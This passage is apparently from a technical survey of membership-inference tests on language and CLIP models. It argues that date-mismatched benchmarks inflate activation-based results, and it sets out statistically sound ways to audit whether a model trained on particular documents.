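| arXiv, all earlier months against one | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
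| LAION-MI | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The blind baselines outperformed the membership tests on every benchmark, though only slightly on three. The tests may still detect some real signal, but these benchmarks can't show it.

Researchers had tried to match the two groups in several of the benchmarks. One team compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, but the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain terms such as "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month. Another team compared Project Gutenberg books and matched their original publication years. However, the site had changed its preface format between the two collection dates, so links ended in ".htm" in one group and ".html" in the other. Even without the prefaces, a blind baseline had a TPR of 16.6% at 1% FPR.

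LAION-MI, a benchmark of captioned images, has a subtler flaw. Its non-member captions are machine translations, and its developers selected examples so that members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. A few member captions still contained characters that the translation software never produces, such as a particular kind of space. These captions hardly affect the AUC, but they matter at low false-positive rates.

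Newer benchmarks often have the same problem. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) found that blind baselines had AUCs of 0.999 on an updated WikiMIA and 0.991 on a set of Flickr photographs, slightly above the best membership tests. On WikiMIA-hard, the blind AUC was only 0.577, compared with 0.640 for the best membership test. Image features alone failed to separate members from non-members on LAION-MI, so its images appear to be better matched than its captions.

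### Probes that learn from random labels

Several teams have tested released language models using hidden states instead of outputs. Their methods differ most in where the classifier gets its examples of members and non-members. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, avoided using dates at this stage:

1. Collect texts that appeared after the model's release, or have a chatbot write similar ones.
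2. Randomly label half of them as members, and fine-tune a copy of the model on that half.
3. Put every text into a short prompt, pass it through the copy, and record one layer's activation at the last token.
4. Train a linear probe to separate the two halves.
5. Apply the probe to the original model's activations for the text in question.

Because the labels are random, the probe can't learn to use dates. But Liu and colleagues evaluated it on WikiMIA and on their own benchmark, ArxivMIA, which compares abstracts from an older training collection with abstracts from 2024. They used a fifth of each benchmark to choose the layer and didn't report which layers worked best.

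The probe's AUC on WikiMIA was 0.698 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.681 for OPT-6.7B, compared with 0.585 to 0.658 for tests that use the models' outputs. Its best AUC on ArxivMIA was about 0.60. On another model, a probe trained on scientific abstracts did almost as well on WikiMIA as one trained on Wikipedia text (0.732 against 0.743), so it had learned a signal that was not specific to one kind of text. That signal could come from the model's training on the WikiMIA pages or from its training on other text about the same events. A model trained on news reports about a 2014 hurricane may process a Wikipedia page about that hurricane differently from a page about a later storm, even if it was trained on neither page.

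The study's best-controlled test used a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on parts of two question sets, with one pass over the questions from one set and two passes over those from the other. Members and non-members came from the same question sets. The AUCs were 0.540 and 0.519. With about 800 examples in each group, chance alone typically moves the AUC by 0.014, so the second result is compatible with guessing.

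### Classifiers that learn the benchmark's labels

*LUMIA* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2024) has no such protection against differences in date. It averaged each layer's activations over all tokens in a text, trained a small classifier for each layer on 80% of the benchmark's labelled examples, and reported the layer with the highest AUC on the remaining 20%. If the members are older than the non-members, the classifier can learn to recognise older text.

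On WikiMIA, LUMIA's AUC was 0.99, compared with 0.987 for a blind baseline. Its lead was much larger on some other date-based benchmarks, such as Temporal Wikipedia, where it scored 0.93 against 0.80. That lead doesn't necessarily come from membership information, because the blind baselines were deliberately simple and a language model's activations represent topic and style in far more detail than word counts do.

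Two other results suggest that LUMIA mostly detected differences in the text. Its AUC on WikiMIA was already 0.97 with the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and rose only to between 0.98 and 0.99 with the 12-billion-parameter version, which has far more capacity to memorise. In the Pythia models, LUMIA also did best on date-based benchmarks at early layers, around 3 to 5, where a model has done relatively little processing. On MIMIR, which has no date split, it did best at around layer 10 and layers 15 to 18. In the GPT-Neo models, however, it did best at deeper layers on both kinds of benchmark.

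MIMIR takes members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its held-out data. On the least filtered version of MIMIR, LUMIA's AUC for Pythia-12B was 0.57 to 0.60 on six of seven sources. With 200 members and 200 non-members in the test portion, the AUC of a classifier that guesses at random would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.03. Choosing the best of several dozen layers would raise the reported AUC further, although Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the effect. On the seventh source, computer code from GitHub, LUMIA's AUC was 0.77, but the model's loss alone had an AUC of 0.678.

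Other versions of MIMIR exclude non-members that share many word sequences with the training data. For medical papers, LUMIA's AUC rose from 0.58 in the least filtered version to 0.98 in the strictest one, and the AUC of the loss rose from 0.506 to 0.780. The model was the same, but filtering had removed the non-members that most resembled training text, so the rest were easier to tell apart from members.

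Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Breadcrumbs*, report much higher scores on the least filtered version. Their method, memTrace, measures how far each token's vector moves between layers, how the model's confidence varies along the text, and how its attention is spread. They train a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on these measurements and the benchmark's labels. Single-layer tests worked best in the middle layers. memTrace's AUC averaged 0.85 across MIMIR, WikiMIA and BookMIA. On MIMIR's Wikipedia texts, it had an AUC of 0.89 with Pythia-6.9B, whereas LUMIA had 0.57 with Pythia-12B and output-based tests were close to 0.5.

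The results for LLaMA-7B suggest that membership isn't the main explanation for this gap. Pythia and GPT-Neo were trained on the Pile, but LLaMA-7B was trained on a different collection, so whether a text was in the Pile's training set or its held-out data should have little to do with whether LLaMA was trained on it. Yet memTrace's AUCs for LLaMA were 0.90 on Wikipedia, 0.85 on posts from the forum Hacker News and 0.80 on medical papers. The first two were the highest for any model. The classifier was probably using some difference between the two groups of texts, or in how the researchers processed them. For example, several of its features depend partly on text length, so a classifier that used only length would be a helpful control. The main results include no blind baseline.

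### Rewritten articles as non-members

Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, tried to remove the date problem by taking all their texts from August 2017. They kept half of a set of news articles as members and had software rewrite the other half. In one version the software translated the articles into French and back, in another it replaced 15% of the tokens, and in a third it paraphrased the whole text.

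Their method, NA-PDD, starts with 100 reference texts from each group and records which neurons are active, meaning their output exceeds 1. A "member neuron" is active for members more than 1.5 times as often as for non-members, and a "non-member neuron" is the reverse. The method uses the ten layers where member neurons most outnumber non-member neurons. It scores a new text by dividing the share of member neurons that are active by the share of non-member neurons that are active, so shares of 30% and 20% give a score of 1.5. A higher score counts as evidence of membership. Tang and colleagues don't identify the ten layers, but they found that the number of layers used made little difference.

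The AUC ranged from 0.921 to 0.997 on the rewritten news, from 0.716 to 0.758 on WikiMIA, and from 0.572 to 0.593 on ArxivMIA. The most likely reason for the gap is that only the news benchmark compares human writing with machine rewriting. The reference texts differ in the same way, so the "member neurons" may respond to ordinary journalism. Tang and colleagues compared NA-PDD with nine other methods, but none was a blind baseline, which would classify the texts without using the model.

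The benchmark also oddly counts rewritten articles as non-members. OPT, one of the two models tested on it, trained on the news collection that supplied the articles, so it may well have trained on the originals. A newspaper that owned those originals would want an audit to find them.

Such tests can be very sensitive to rewriting. When Makhija and colleagues used software to replace about 15% of the words in member texts, memTrace classified only 13% to 27% of the texts as members. Either the signal depends on exact wording, as a true membership signal might, or the replacement words changed the activations in ways unrelated to training.

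### Why activations are especially exposed

A loss-based test reduces each text to one number. The loss can differ between old and new text, but a single threshold can exploit only that difference. An activation contains thousands of numbers, which represent topic, style, format and source because these properties help predict the next token. A classifier trained on labelled activations will use whatever best separates the groups, and differences in these properties are often much larger than any trace of a text that the model processed once among billions.

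Activations from a model other than the one under test can also separate members from non-members. Emelyanov and colleagues cite a study in which features from DINOv2, a separate image encoder, did this on an image benchmark with an AUC of 0.949. They argue that adding such embeddings to a membership test worsens the problem of mismatched data.

A blind baseline based on word counts can miss differences that activations represent, so NART's blind-baseline results don't rule them out. A stricter check is to confirm that the whole activation test fails on a model of similar quality that can't have trained on the supposed members.

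### A matched benchmark for CLIP

In *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, Gomez (2026) shows what can happen when the mismatch is removed. CLIP models have one encoder for images and another for captions, and training increases the cosine similarity between the vectors for an image and its own caption. Earlier studies took members from LAION-400M, a web collection, and non-members from other collections with different captions and image sizes.

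Gomez trained a new CLIP model on 400 million pairs from a single shuffled collection, after setting some pairs aside at random. Members and non-members therefore had the same origin and processing. The test used 27,000 of each. The table gives the AUC for the same network design under both arrangements.

| Test | Different collections | Matched data |
|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline using only captions | 0.984 | 0.501 |
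| Similarity of image and caption | 0.759 | 0.511 |
| Classifier on the embeddings | 0.935 | 0.501 |
| Average similarity with units randomly switched off | 0.983 | 0.526 |
| Loss and gradients | 0.888 | 0.535 |

Of these tests, the classifier on the embeddings is the closest to the activation tests on language models. Its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 73.8% to 0.9%, which is no better than guessing. The fourth test is a standard way to detect out-of-distribution inputs, so its near-perfect score on different collections suggests that the earlier benchmarks measured out-of-distribution detection. Gomez considered only his own test, which uses the loss and its gradients, to be reliably better than chance, but its TPR at 1% FPR was just 1.75%.

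The two columns come from different models, although both trained on about 400 million pairs. A further experiment shows that detection is still possible with matched data. Gomez trained smaller versions on 4 million and 40 million pairs, with 32 passes through the data each time. The similarity test had an AUC of 0.941 with 4 million pairs, 0.625 with 40 million and 0.511 with about 400 million. The signal weakened as each pair's share of the training shrank.

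Gomez derived an upper limit on the average difference in similarity between members and non-members. It is proportional to T/N, where T is the number of passes and N is the number of pairs. If both groups follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and their means differ by Δ, the AUC is

Φ(Δ/(√2 σ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An AUC of 0.625 corresponds to a gap of about 0.45σ. Ten times as much data should reduce the gap to 0.045σ and the AUC to about 0.513, close to the measured 0.511. The same calculation fits the step from 4 million to 40 million pairs less well, as it predicts 0.56 instead of 0.625. The limit applies only to tests based on overall similarity, so it doesn't rule out better tests that use gradients or other internal information.

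### The false-positive problem

Better benchmarks would show which methods work, but they wouldn't be enough to support an accusation against a particular company. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that the accuser has to know how often the test would flag the document in question if the developer had left it out. Measuring that directly would mean training the model many times without the document. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the rest of the training data, and even the developer could rarely afford to.

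Most studies instead apply the test to other documents that the model didn't train on, which measures the false-positive rate for those documents rather than for the document in question. A document might have a low loss in half of all models that never trained on it, while every comparison document has a high loss. A test that flags low loss would then produce no false alarms on the comparison documents, but its false-positive rate for this document would be 50%.

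Choosing comparison documents from just after the model's training cutoff reduces differences in date, but limits the test to documents from just before it. The developer may also have collected that source a year before the cutoff, or updated the model after it. A random split of known training data avoids these problems, but its false-positive rate applies to that model and data, not to another company's product.

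Some researchers have proposed that authors compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still predict the published version better, because so many other pages mention Harry Potter. The objection applies less to private medical scans, which nobody quotes or reviews, but copies at another hospital could have a similar effect.

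*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) considers the same question of evidence in copyright disputes.

### Planting evidence in advance

Zhang and colleagues propose a test with a false-positive rate that the data owner can calculate. A hospital that publishes case reports could draw a random code from a list of 1,000 and hide it in the web page of each report. It would then rank all 1,000 codes by how strongly the model appears to have trained on them, for instance by loss. If the published code ranks among the top k of n codes, the false-positive rate is at most k/n.

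If the model never trained on the code, the random draw didn't affect the model or its ranking of the codes. Only k codes can be in the top k, so the draw had at most a k/n chance of picking one of them. For a code ranked fourth out of 1,000, that limit is 0.4%.

The argument works for any score, so an auditor with white-box access could rank the codes by their activations, as long as the scoring method doesn't depend on which code the hospital published. The code must also be meaningless, so that nobody discusses it elsewhere. Liu and colleagues got weak results on text that a model had trained on only once or twice, which suggests that the hospital should repeat the code in many reports. The main drawback is that the method can't help with documents already online.

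Watermarking works similarly. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text tends to favour the same words, which a statistical test can detect. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which watermarking 5% of the training text was enough. They also accept verbatim extraction as evidence, since a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance. Extraction works on text that is already online, but only if the model has memorised it.

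### Calibrating against withheld documents

An owner who has kept some documents private can use them for comparison. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, set out the conditions under which this gives valid results. Their method divides each document into chunks, scores the chunks using the model's token probabilities, and combines the scores in a way that lets a few strong passages count heavily. It then compares the document's score with those of n documents that the model definitely did not train on. If r of them score at least as high, the p-value is

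(1 + r)/(n + 1).

With 99 withheld documents, one of which scores higher than the target, the p-value is 2/100, or 0.02.

The key condition is exchangeability, which means that if the developer didn't use the target document, its score must be equally likely to take any place when ranked with the withheld documents. A publisher could arrange this by withholding a random tenth of its archive before releasing the rest, as long as publication doesn't affect other training data. The guarantee holds for any scoring rule fixed in advance, so an activation score could replace the token probabilities, though Niu and colleagues did not test one.

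To flag suspicious documents in a large collection, the framework uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false accusations among the flagged documents. The procedure sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its position times q/m, where q is the permitted share. It then flags the document with that p-value and all those before it. With 100 documents to test, q at 10% and a comparison group of 99 withheld documents, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so the procedure flags either at least ten documents or none. An auditor who expects to find only a few members needs a much larger comparison group.

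Niu and colleagues also calculated how much an imperfect match weakens the guarantee on false positives. If the actual joint distribution of the scores differs from an exchangeable one by at most δ in the probability of any event, the limit on false positives rises by at most δ. A 5% limit becomes 15% if δ is 0.1. The auditor usually can't measure δ, and date differences can make it large. One of the framework's case studies uses books from 2021 or earlier as members and books from 2023 as non-members, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply there. Another uses scientific papers from the Pile's official training and held-out sets, which match each other better.

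### Conditions for an activation-based audit

An audit of a released model that relies on activations should meet these conditions:

1. The comparison documents come from the same source and period as the target documents and have had the same processing. Ideally, the owner withheld them at random before the developer collected any data.
2. Strong blind baselines, including one that uses embeddings from an unrelated model, do no better than chance at separating the groups, even at low false-positive rates.
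3. The activation test also does no better than chance on a comparable model that can't have trained on the target documents.
4. The auditor fixes the layer, the classifier and the threshold before scoring the target documents, and no author, patient or source document appears in both the classifier's training data and the final test.
5. There are enough unused documents to support the claimed false-positive rate. A p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999.
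6. The owner can rule out other routes by which the content could have reached the model, such as copies, quotations and summaries, or limits the claim accordingly.
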